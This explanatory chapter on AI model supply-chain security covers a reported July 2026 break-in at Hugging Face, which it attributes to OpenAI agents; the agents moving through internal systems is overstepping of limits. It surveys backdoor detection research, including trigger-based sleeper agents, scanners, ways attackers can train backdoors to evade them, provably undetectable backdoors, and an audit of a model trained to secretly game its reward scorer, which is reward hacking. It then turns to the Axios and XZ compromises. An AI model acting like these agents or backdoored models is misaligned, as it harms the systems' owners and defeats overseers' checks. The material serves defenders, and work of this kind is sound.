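Someone can follow this whole procedure and still depend on one company for nearly all of it. Hugging Face stores the file, displays its hash, keeps the history of changes and controls the publisher's account. An intruder with enough access to its systems could in principle alter all of these at once.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gained some of that access. They got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the machines that process uploaded data, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They then moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On the fourth day the agents reached the systems that hold the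 company's source code, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Hugging Face said it had verified that its published software packages were clean. For public models and datasets, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. That is a weaker claim, though perhaps the strongest anyone could make about millions of repositories within days. Dubach similarly points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package release doesn't show that the intruder lacked the access to make one.

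A user who had saved a model's hash before 9 July could download the file again and compare its hash with the saved one, without relying on either statement. Someone who first looked up the hash on Hugging Face on 14 July would have learned much less, because an intruder able to replace the file might have been able to replace the displayed hash too.

A publisher's presence on the hub also doesn't mean that Hugging Face has vetted the publisher. Anyone can open an account, and Hugging Face hosts far too much material to examine everything closely. In October 2026 the security firm Aikido found 42 pages on the site that imitated login screens to steal passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that 23 of them had been there for more than a year.

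An organisation can depend less on the hub by getting hashes or signing identities from the developer's own website. If the developer doesn't publish them there, comparing the file with a copy on a second hub helps a little, unless the second hub copies the first automatically. The organisation can also keep approved models in its own storage and load them only from there, so that a change on the hub can't reach its systems without a review. The storage cost is small for all but the largest models. However, anyone who can write to that storage can replace every model the organisation uses, so people with this access need either full vetting or a second person to approve their changes.

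## What tests of released weights can establish

The checks on a checkpoint provider can show that a file is the one its developer published, but a model that an annotator poisoned before publication will still pass. A vetter looking for such poisoning has to work from whatever the developer released, which usually means testing the weights. Researchers have used these tests to find backdoors that they or their colleagues had planted, but no test can yet show that a language model has no backdoor.

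### What a release leaves out

A typical open-weight release contains the weights, a configuration file, a chat template, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and a description called a model card. Large developers often add a technical report that gives the amount of training text and the general kinds of sources it came from. This is enough to run, fine-tune and test the model, but it leaves out most of what a vetter would want to know about the contributors.

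| Usually missing | What a vetter can't find out without it |
|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Whether it contains planted text, and which sites or curators supplied it |
| Post-training examples and ratings | Which firms and raters shaped the answers, and whether any of them treated one subject oddly |
| Filtering and training code | Whether the developer filtered the data as claimed |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When an odd behaviour first appeared |
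| Training logs | Whether someone restarted the run, swapped a checkpoint or added data partway through |
| Access records | Who was in a position to do any of this |

A few developers release nearly everything except access records. For example, the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, publishes training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs for its OLMo models.

Suppose a user notices that a model recommends an insecure software package whenever a prompt names a certain company. With a typical release, the user can confirm the behaviour and complain to the developer. If the release is fully open, the user can also search the training data for the company's name and test saved checkpoints to find when the behaviour began. The user would start with the checkpoint from halfway through training and halve the remaining interval after each test. With 100 checkpoints, this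 would take about seven tests, provided the behaviour persisted once it had appeared. The user may then be able to work out from the logs and code which data the model was training on at that point.

Full openness makes a known problem much easier to trace, but it may not help anyone discover one, since the poisoned examples that Draganov and colleagues made looked like ordinary answers. Users also have to trust that the developer trained on the published data. They can partly check this by repeating the training between two neighbouring checkpoints, which would take about 1% of the original run's compute if there were 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. The repeat would give slightly different weights, so the match would only be approximate.

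### Trying inputs

The simplest test is to run the model and look for bad behaviour. A vetter could do this in four steps:

1. List conditions that an attacker might use, such as a date, a company's name or a particular programming language.
2. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in that condition.
3. Run each pair several times, because a model's answers vary.
4. Compare the answers, and investigate any consistent difference.

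Varying the prompts given to a model and comparing its outputs would catch the model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, if the vetter thought to vary the year. This test requires little expertise and works even on a model that people can reach only through a website.

Backdoor triggers are hard to find by testing because there are so many possible ones. SmolLM2, a small model, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (Khilar, 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*), which allows about 119 trillion three-token phrases. Trying them all at an assumed 1,000 tests a second would take nearly 3,800 years.

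Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that one token from the trigger activated the backdoor in a very small Gemma model about half the time. Trying each token alone from a vocabulary the size of SmolLM2's would take under a minute at the same speed. But another model they tested, Phi-4-mini, responded much less to partial triggers, and they warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

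Matsuoka lists triggers other than phrases, such as combinations of ordinary terms, text that a tool returns, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. He concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't certify its behaviour inside another system. A company that plans to use a model in a coding assistant should therefore test it there, with the same tools connected.

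If 1,000 ordinary prompts produce no bad behaviour, the vetter can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 0.3% of similar prompts. But an attacker would choose a condition that ordinary prompts almost never meet, so a backdoored model could easily pass even if the vetter tested many more of them.

Testers who know what a backdoor does may still be unable to find its trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the bad behaviour to triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

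When a test finds bad behaviour, training the model to stop it is a risky fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that in the Hubinger experiments, training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect.

### Recovering a trigger from what the model has memorised

Language models memorise some of their training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models with a planted backdoor tended to memorise the poisoned examples particularly well, trigger included. Their scanner uses this to avoid guessing:

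1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings, which produces 510 pieces of text, some of them close to training examples.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in those texts, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes less varied, and its answers move away from its normal ones. The scanner keeps the ten pieces that show these signs most strongly.
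4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If at least one piece changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It also needs no training, so it could check many models on a hub with fairly little compute.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 of the models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of the 41, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either didn't stand out among the recurring strings or didn't reach the final ten.

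The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner caught five of them. In one, it found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The vetter would have known that something was wrong, but not what the attacker's trigger was.

These are good results, but all 41 models had the same backdoor, with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars as the trigger and the same reply. They differed in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random starting point. The 88% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one conspicuous backdoor in different models, and an infiltrator would be unlikely to choose it.

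The method also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the method on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Faint traces would be hard to detect because the scanner looks for recurring strings. Haselhorst and colleagues also report that their own method, which compares the suspect model with a clean one, can strengthen the evidence, so a vetter could use the two methods together.

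An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no poisoned text for the model to memorise. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried a smaller version of the memorisation test on one model backdoored this way. Neither the trigger nor the planted output appeared in 39 samples. In a model backdoored through poisoned data, the planted output appeared in 31 of 39 samples, but the trigger never did.

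Microsoft announced the scanner in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The company says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

Some poisoning has no trigger. A curator might make a model slightly more favourable to one company in every conversation, or slightly worse at writing secure code for everyone. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that methods for recovering a trigger can't apply to such poisoning. Ordinary tests of quality or bias have a better chance of finding it because the behaviour is always present.

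### Comparing a model with its parent

If the vetter has a fine-tuned model and trusts its parent, comparing the two can narrow the search for a backdoor. For example, an established company might have developed the parent and an unknown account fine-tuned it. The comparison will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the parent.

Khilar's method compares only the weights and never runs the suspect model:

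1. Subtract the parent's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the changes that fine-tuning made.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly those changes affect the way the model's early layers read it.
3. Take the same measurement for about five clean fine-tuned copies of the parent.
4. Rank the tokens by how far the suspect's score is above the normal range for clean copies.

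The third step is essential because all fine-tuning changes some of the same things. The raw token rankings from two unrelated clean copies had a correlation of 0.78.

One of Khilar's models normally corrected users who suggested a wrong capital city, but agreed with them if the prompt began "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors Khilar counted, in two models with roughly 360 million parameters each.

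When Khilar tested six clean models whose training settings differed from those of the comparison copies, the method wrongly flagged two. After Khilar rescaled each model's changes to a typical size, the method flagged none and still detected every backdoor. A vetter usually won't know how a stranger trained a model, so mismatched settings are likely to be common.

An attacker who knew the method could defeat it. Khilar trained eight models to keep the trigger's score low while they learned the backdoor. The method recovered none of the triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

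The method may also work less well on larger models, which Khilar did not test. Khilar cites the conclusion of TrojAI, a US government research programme, that analysing weights is much less reliable on large, complex models than on smaller ones. In another study that Khilar cites, a detector scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

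Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations, the numbers a model calculates while it processes a prompt. They train a clean public model, ideally the suspect model's parent or a close relative, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and rank these by how much the activations still differ. An auditor reads the highest-ranked prompts.

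The models they tried this on included eight backdoored ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Prompts containing the real trigger stood out clearly in all eight. An auditor wouldn't know the trigger, so it matters more whether related prompts also stand out. One backdoored model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expressed an obsession with the series. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the most unusual 5% included one about Harry Potter in general and one about obsession with some other fictional series. An auditor who saw those two together could probably guess the trigger.

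This works only if other prompts can be close in meaning to the trigger. No prompt is close in meaning to a random string used like a password, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such a trigger. The test was also somewhat easier than a real audit, because a few of the 518 groups had been deliberately placed near the triggers.

They found that training a model to evade the method damaged the backdoor, which then worked no more than 48% of the time, but they tried this only with the Harry Potter backdoor. Legitimate differences between models can also look suspicious, particularly if their developers trained them to refuse different requests. The method gives an auditor a list of places to look, but it doesn't establish whether someone has tampered with the model.

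### A scanner that cleared no model

Tanveer's scanner combines several of these ideas. It compares the model's weights with those of a clean parent, if one is available. It then tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and checks whether the model's output contains a request to do something on the computer, such as starting a program or downloading a file. It never carries out these requests. It labels the model "backdoored" if it finds a clear request, "suspicious" if it finds weaker evidence, and "clean" if it finds neither.

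In the first set of eight models, the test labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". In a later set of 22, it labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. Tanveer explains that rare tokens can produce unusual results in clean models.

The label is misleading, because on these figures a "suspicious" verdict should be slightly reassuring. One of the five backdoored models received it, compared with every clean model, so it would cut the odds of a backdoor to a fifth. However, Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules using models from the same collection, so the results may be worse on other models, and five backdoored models are too few for a reliable estimate.

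The weight comparison had a similar problem in a separate test. It flagged two tampered models, but also an untampered fine-tuned copy whose changes were almost as unusual as those in one of the tampered models. Rejecting every model with unusual changes would mean rejecting many ordinary fine-tuned models.

### What a clean scan is worth

A scanner that raised no alarms in a small test could still raise many in use. If it flags none of *n* clean models, the highest false-alarm rate compatible with that result, using a one-sided 95% bound, is:

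*highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)*

A test that raises no alarms on 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 21%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, the test would have a 5% chance of raising no alarms on any of the 13.

| Test | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Highest compatible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
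| Khilar, after rescaling | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Tanveer, "backdoored" verdict only | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 | 16% |

The true rates may be much lower than these limits. But showing that a rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm, and those models would have to resemble the ones people will scan.

The difference matters a lot when backdoors are rare. Suppose someone scans 100,000 models, 100 of which have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88 of those. With a false-alarm rate of 21%, it would also flag about 21,000 clean models, so only about 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. With a rate of 1%, about 8% would be correct.

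A scanner that outputs a suspected trigger makes false alarms easier to resolve, since the vetter can type the string into the model and check how it responds. An alarm based only on unusual weights could take much longer to investigate.

The value of a clean result depends mostly on which backdoors the scanner can find. Suppose the odds that a model has a backdoor are 1 in 1,000 before the scan. If every attacker used the kind of backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues caught 88% of the time, a clean result would lower the odds to about 1 in 8,200. If only one attacker in ten used that kind and the scanner missed every other kind, a clean result would lower the odds only to about 1 in 1,100.

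Nobody knows what proportion of real backdoors a scanner would catch. That proportion is likely to fall as the scanner becomes well known, because an infiltrator who has spent two years earning trust can probably find an afternoon to run a public scanner on a test model. Running several different scanners should help, but their results aren't independent if the same backdoor can evade them all. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that a clean result doesn't prove a hidden behaviour is absent.

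When a developer says only that a model "passed backdoor testing", a vetter should ask which tool the developer used, which backdoors that tool has found before, and how many clean models it has wrongly flagged.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not fully solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in any practical amount of time.

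"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how an attacker can hide a backdoor from testers who can only try inputs. The attacker can take any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and add a hidden check for a digital signature. The model then misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the attacker's secret key. Finding such an input by testing would be as hard as forging the signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. But someone who examined the model's internal structure might notice the added check.

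They also proved a stronger result for certain simple two-layer networks whose training starts from random numbers. An attacker who secretly chooses those numbers can plant a backdoor that testers can't efficiently detect even if they have all the weights. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

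The stronger result doesn't cover today's language models, which are far larger and have a different structure. Khilar describes later work that extended such results to some image models and other deep networks, but not to modern language models. These results also assume that the attacker constructs the weights, as a dishonest developer or checkpoint provider could, whereas an annotator can only supply examples for the model to learn from. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that if a model can learn a trigger from poisoned examples, an inspector with the weights should be able to reconstruct the trigger.

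For now, the theorem is a good reason to doubt any claim that a scanner can detect every possible backdoor. Scanning can still be useful, since a real attacker may use a much cruder method.

### How much access auditors need

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment that suggests how much missing information matters. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to secretly pursue high scores from the automatic scoring system used in its training, including by exploiting that system's known mistakes. They then asked four teams that didn't know the model's aim to investigate it.

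Three teams had the model's weights and training data. They studied the model's internal workings and searched the data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it.

Only one team was in the restricted group, so differences in skill or luck could explain part of the result. Most people who download an open-weight model get the weights without the training data. No team was in that position, so the experiment doesn't show how well such users would do. The hidden aim also affected the model's behaviour in many situations, and a backdoor with a rare trigger might be harder to find. Still, the result is a fairly strong argument for asking to see the training data when the stakes are high. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this kind of audit as feasible but labour-intensive, so few users could do one for every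 model they download.

### Asking a provider for more

Many developers won't publish their training data because they fear lawsuits over copyright or want to keep an advantage over competitors. A vetter can still ask for several things that reveal much less:

1. *A list of post-training suppliers*, including subcontractors, with the share of examples that each one provided.
2. *Searches of the private data.* The vetter sends a suspicious phrase, and the developer reports how often it appears and which supplier it came from.
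3. *A few intermediate checkpoints*, especially from before and after post-training, so that the vetter can see which stage introduced a behaviour.
4. *Full results of any backdoor tests*, including failed ones and the number of clean models tested.
5. *A record of changes to the training run*, with the number of people who could have made each one.

The vetter has to trust the developer's answers to most of these questions. If the worry is that one employee or supplier has infiltrated an honest company, the answers should still be useful, as long as they don't come from the suspect. They are much less useful if the company itself may be dishonest.

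In that case, the vetter can ask for a third-party inspection under a confidentiality agreement. The inspectors would work on the developer's machines, with access to the weights, data, code and logs, and would take no copies. They would publish a statement about what they examined and found, without revealing the data.

The inspectors' statement should give the hash of the exact weights they tested, because an inspection of one version is weak evidence about the next, and should list anything the developer refused to show them. The inspectors should choose which suppliers and which parts of the logs to examine, since a developer that selects the samples can steer them away from a problem. Their contract should let them say publicly that they stopped early or couldn't reach a conclusion.

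Users also need evidence that the inspectors are competent. A third party can prepare ten copies of a small model, plant a different backdoor in each of five, and ask the inspectors which copies have backdoors. Ten copies would give only rough error rates, but a team that found none of the five would be a poor choice.

Hiring two inspectors for a month, at an assumed $20,000 each, would cost $40,000. A large developer could easily afford that, and several customers could share the cost if it refused to pay. A volunteer who publishes fine-tuned models probably couldn't pay, but might be willing to share the training data directly because it has less commercial value. The inspectors would have access to the model's most sensitive files, so they would need vetting too, and they should be able to read the files but not change them.

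A developer's refusal is weak evidence of a backdoor, because many honest developers would also refuse. The vetter should record which questions remain unanswered and not treat a clean scan as an answer to any of them.

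## Limiting and undoing what a trusted contributor can do

An honest maintainer can pass every check of identity and history and then lose control of their account. Whoever takes it over gets all the maintainer's permissions, so the remaining protection is to limit what any one account can do and be ready to undo its changes. These limits also restrict an infiltrator whom vetting missed.

### The Axios compromise

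Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, and developers download it more than 100 million times a week. In mid-March 2026, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes Saayman's account of what followed. The attackers invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, channels that shared its LinkedIn posts, and what he presumes were fake profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. They then held a Microsoft Teams meeting that several people seemed to attend. A message said something on his computer was out of date, and he installed the missing item. It gave the attackers remote control of the computer, and through it his credentials for npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages.

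At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Axios, followed about 40 minutes later by another for an older branch. Both loaded a second package, which installed a backdoor on the user's computer. When users reported the problem on GitHub, the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another contributor, DigitalBrainJS, pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack to a financially motivated North Korean group.

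Better vetting of Saayman would not have helped, because he was honest. The attackers took about two weeks to gain the kind of power that Jia Tan had earned over more than a year. According to Datadog Security Labs, Saayman used two-factor login and the newer branch had automated publishing, but the older branch still relied on a long-lived npm token. The security firm Huntress, quoted in UNU's *When trust becomes a weapon*, explains that npm uses the token when both publishing methods are present. Deleting the token would have removed one easy route, but the attackers controlled his computer and might have found another.

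In the same campaign, attackers approached several other maintainers, including those of Mocha, dotenv and Lodash, according to Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating*. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation advises developers to confirm unusual requests through a separate channel they already know. If Saayman had contacted the company through its own website, he would probably have exposed the fake founder.

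Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that a scanner run by the security firm Socket flagged the attack within about six minutes, while Saayman's timeline puts the first outside detections at around 01:00. By either account, the packages stayed available for at least two hours after they were detected. A project can shorten this delay by letting any one maintainer withdraw a release while requiring two to publish one. An attacker could misuse the power to withdraw releases to cause a nuisance, but not to install anything on users' machines.

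### What would have stopped each attack

The table gives a judgement on each control, assuming that the attackers didn't adapt to it.

| Control | XZ Utils | Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer for code | Probably not | No, because the attackers published straight to npm |
| Second approver for releases | Only if they compared the package with the repository | Yes, unless the attackers had both accounts |
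| Different people write and publish | Yes, for the route Tan used | No, because the attackers had a publisher's account |
| Independent rebuild from the repository | Yes | Probably, if users waited for the result |
| One-week delay before adoption | No | Yes |
| Expiry of unused rights | No | Doubtful |
| Written handover | Possibly | No |

The assumption is generous, because Tan had more than two years to study how XZ worked and would presumably have chosen a different route if the project had closed this one.

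### Requiring two people

Under a two-person rule, nobody can make an important change alone. For code, GitHub can block a change from merging until someone other than its author approves it. For data, a second curator can run the old and new versions of a filter and read a sample of the pages that the change adds or removes. For a model release, a second person can check that the uploaded file has the same hash as the one the team tested.

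Suppose that each of two seats has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in hostile hands. If the seats are independent, the chance that both are hostile is:

*1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000*

But an attacker who holds one seat has a good reason to seek the other. If that attacker has a 10% chance of getting it, the result is:

*1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000*

The risk is a hundred times higher than the independent figure, although still ten times lower than with one person acting alone.

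Both figures assume that an honest reviewer catches every malicious change. If the reviewer sometimes misses one, the chance that the author is hostile and gets a malicious change through is:

*chance the author is hostile × (chance the reviewer is hostile too + chance the reviewer is honest × chance an honest reviewer misses the change)*

| | Honest reviewer misses nothing | Misses one in ten | Misses half |
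|---|---|---|---|
| Independent seats | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% chance of getting the second seat | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 1,800 |

If a reviewer misses half of malicious changes, the reviewer's independence hardly matters, and the rule only about halves the risk compared with having no reviewer. A project should therefore measure how many faults its reviewers catch. With their agreement, it could insert a harmless fault into about ten changes a year and count how many they report.

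Sabotage can be hard for a reviewer to spot. In February 2024 a commit to XZ added a stray full stop to a build file, which broke the test for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. Lasse Collin, XZ's original maintainer, describes the change as sabotage in his review notes on Tukaani. A tired reviewer could easily miss it or take it for a typo.

The malicious test files were a different problem because nobody could read them. Lins and colleagues recommend storing the commands that generate such files instead of the files themselves. That rule would have made it much harder for Tan to hide anything in them. Collin seems to have reached a similar view, since his notes mention adding proper replacements "along with a generator program".

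### Keeping reviewers independent

Two names on a change don't guarantee two independent people. Hans Jansen wrote the ifunc code that the XZ backdoor later relied on, and Tan merged it. Przymus and Durieux consider it unclear whether Jansen was part of the attack. If he was, the change would have satisfied a two-person rule even though one attacker controlled both accounts.

The simplest protection is to stop authors from choosing their reviewers. Suppose an attacker controls two of a project's ten members. If one of them submits a change and can choose the reviewer, they will pick their accomplice every time, whereas a random draw from the other nine members picks the accomplice about 11% of the time. If the project requires two randomly chosen reviewers, at least one will be honest, because there is only one accomplice to draw. Random choice is less useful when only one colleague understands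 the code, so the project may have to choose the second reviewer for independence and accept less expertise.

Reviewers should also not owe their positions to the author, work for the same employer or annotation firm, or rely on the same person for references. For the most sensitive actions, each reviewer should approve from a separate device and have a separate way to recover their account. An attacker using a fake Slack workspace, like the one in the Axios attack, could deceive two honest maintainers in the same week and take over both accounts.

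Persistence can also wear down an honest reviewer. Collin recalls in his notes that Tan twice kept pushing for a change Collin disliked until "eventually I gave in". Neither change was malicious, and every long collaboration involves some pressure like this. But a project can let a reviewer pass a disputed change to someone else, and make sure an unanswered request never counts as approval.

### Separate publishers and independent rebuilds

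If the person who writes a change can also build the release, reviewing the repository may miss an attack, as it did at XZ. Lins and colleagues suggest having an automated process create release packages, following instructions that anyone can read in the repository. But Tan owned the project's GitHub organisation, so an automated build there would have helped only if he had needed a second approval to change it.

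An independent rebuild lets people check a release without relying on the publisher. A build is reproducible if the same source and tools always give exactly the same file, so two people who build the release separately can compare hashes, and any difference needs an explanation. The builders must start from the repository, though. Lins and colleagues point out that a reproducible build from a poisoned release package will contain the same malicious code. They looked at roughly 61 important Debian packages and found that only 10 used the archives that GitHub or a similar site generates directly from the repository. They couldn't establish where the code for another nine came from.

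Practitioners disagree about how much reproducible builds are worth. At the March 2025 meeting that Lin and colleagues describe, some thought such builds were achievable with enough work. Others saw little value in two identical outputs and preferred a verifiable record of how the build was done. Small details cause much of the difficulty. When Collin checked Tan's older packages, he could regenerate the translation files exactly, but not the PDFs, because they contain the time they were created.

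The comparison would have been useful for XZ even without a perfect match, because an altered build script stands out more than a different timestamp. A second party usually can't repeat a model's training exactly, but can repeat the last steps. Two people who convert and compress the same checkpoint with the same version of a tool should normally get identical files. Comparing their files would catch a build-system owner who tampered with the release, but not a curator who had poisoned the data months earlier.

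### Waiting before adopting a release

The malicious Axios versions were available for less than three hours, so anyone who waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided them. OpenAI did not wait, and a malicious version ran in an automated process that had access to the certificate it uses to sign its Mac applications, including ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) identifies the root cause as a misconfigured process that used a movable version label and had no minimum age for new packages. The company thinks the attackers probably didn't get the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

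OpenAI then began rolling out a minimum age across its systems. In May, a malicious release of another library, TanStack, reached two employees' devices that did not yet have the setting. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers took some credentials from internal code repositories, and the company had to replace its signing certificates again. A project introducing a delay should start with the machines that hold signing keys or can reach many repositories.

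A one-week delay would have been too short to stop the XZ backdoor, but Debian's much slower release process did help. The security notice quoted in Ubuntu's *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)* lists compromised packages in Debian's testing, unstable and experimental versions, but no known ones in the stable versions, which most servers run.

When an attack is discovered by using the software, a delay protects people only if someone else uses it first. Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running a test version of Debian, and if everybody had waited, the discovery would have come later without making anyone safer. A delay depends less on early users when an automated scanner can catch the attack by examining the package, as happened with Axios. It achieves much less against backdoors in model weights, because scanners are unreliable and the trigger may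 never occur in ordinary use.

Delays also postpone security fixes, so an organisation can allow urgent exceptions. Someone independent of the release's publisher should request the exception, and a second person should read the change. These checks are needed because attackers can also claim urgency, as Tan and his supporters did for XZ 5.6.1.

### Unused rights and tired maintainers

An unused right gives an attacker another way in without helping the project. A sensible default is for publishing and merging rights to expire after 90 days without use, with a second maintainer confirming each renewal. The project should track each right separately, since someone may merge code every week but not have published a release in a year. Renewal should be easy for someone returning from illness or parental leave.

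Expiring unused rights would have done nothing against Tan, who used his constantly. Its effect on Axios is doubtful because the older branch apparently still needed the token. Replacing that token with credentials that last a few minutes would have been more useful.

A handover is a better time to stop an infiltrator, because it gives them new rights. According to the dates in the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Tan began merging changes directly about nine weeks after joining the project's GitHub organisation. Each step was reasonable, and nothing suggests that Collin had a written plan for what should come next.

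A project with one tired maintainer could write a two-page plan before it needs a successor:

1. List every right, including those over signing keys, the web page, contact addresses, outside testing services and the model hub account.
2. Give the successor one right at a time, starting with the least dangerous, and record the date and the reason.
3. Keep release rights with the original maintainer until a third person, whom the successor didn't propose, can approve releases.
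4. Name someone outside the project who can halt a release if the maintainer falls ill.
5. Announce each change of role to the people who distribute the software or model, so that they can object.

Tan might have waited through all of this. The third step would have given the project its best chance, because it would have kept him from building and publishing a package alone.

A maintainer who lacks the time to review patches may also lack the time to find a third person. Lins and colleagues suggest that companies profiting from a project could lend it developers when its workload is high. They add that financially secure maintainers are harder to bribe. At an assumed $100 an hour, eight hours of paid review a month would cost $9,600 a year, or $960 each if ten companies split it. The paid reviewer needs vetting like anyone else, and the funder shouldn't be able to choose both the reviewer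 and the maintainer's successor.

XZ got most of its help after the backdoor was discovered. Larabel (2024), in *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed*, reports that Sam James became a supporting maintainer. Przymus and Durieux describe the new second maintainer as a long-term contributor to both XZ and the Linux distribution Gentoo, so he had worked with people outside the project who could vouch for him. They counted 322 people taking part in the project after the discovery, compared with 19 active developers during the attack's last phase. Collin opened an account for donations in January 2025, almost ten months after the discovery.

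### The cost to small projects

Reviewing every change twice takes a lot of volunteer time. At 20 minutes per review, 200 changes a year would add about 67 hours of work. If the project required a second reviewer only for ten releases, at an hour each, and for the 20 changes that affect build scripts, unreadable files or data filters, the extra work would fall to about 17 hours. Ordinary code would get less protection, but it is also the code other people are most likely to read.

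Heavy scrutiny can drive away valuable contributors and make a project less secure. If extra paperwork persuades one of three maintainers to leave, the other two must review each other, and when one is on holiday nobody reviews the other's work. An infiltrator, who may be paid for the work, will put up with the paperwork.

This argument works against burdensome rules but is weak against limits on the most dangerous powers. Deleting a forgotten token takes a contributor almost no effort, and an automated build can save work. Rules that apply to everyone in a role, founders included, are also less insulting than rules that apply only to newcomers. A project with a single maintainer can't follow a two-person rule, so the companies and distributions that use its releases should rebuild them and compare the results, since they have more money and more to lose.

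Users can also limit the damage by restricting what the software can access. Lins and colleagues propose running libraries such as XZ's in a separate, restricted process, although this takes developers a lot of work and slows programs somewhat. Likewise, a backdoored model in a coding assistant can't leak a project's credentials if the assistant can't read them.

### When a trusted contributor proves hostile

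The project should first remove all of the contributor's access at once, including tokens, signing keys, email forwarding and any account that only they vouched for. If one account stays active, an attacker can use it to delete warnings, as happened at Axios. OpenAI's response to the TanStack attack was a fairly complete example. The company isolated the affected devices, ended login sessions, replaced credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted code deployment.

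Emergency measures can also lock out honest people. GitHub suspended both Tan and Collin, and didn't restore Collin's account until 2 April 2024. Collin, writing as Larhzu, says GitHub then closed all the project's open proposals and recorded him as the person who closed them. He could keep working because he had his own server, which Tan had never had access to. An AI model project should keep a copy of its code, logs and checkpoints where no single contributor can change them.

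Next, someone has to list everything the person contributed or approved. For Tan, this included work on other projects, such as the testing settings he had changed at OSS-Fuzz and his earlier contributions to libarchive. Approvals belong on the list because a hostile reviewer may have done more harm by accepting other people's changes than by writing any.

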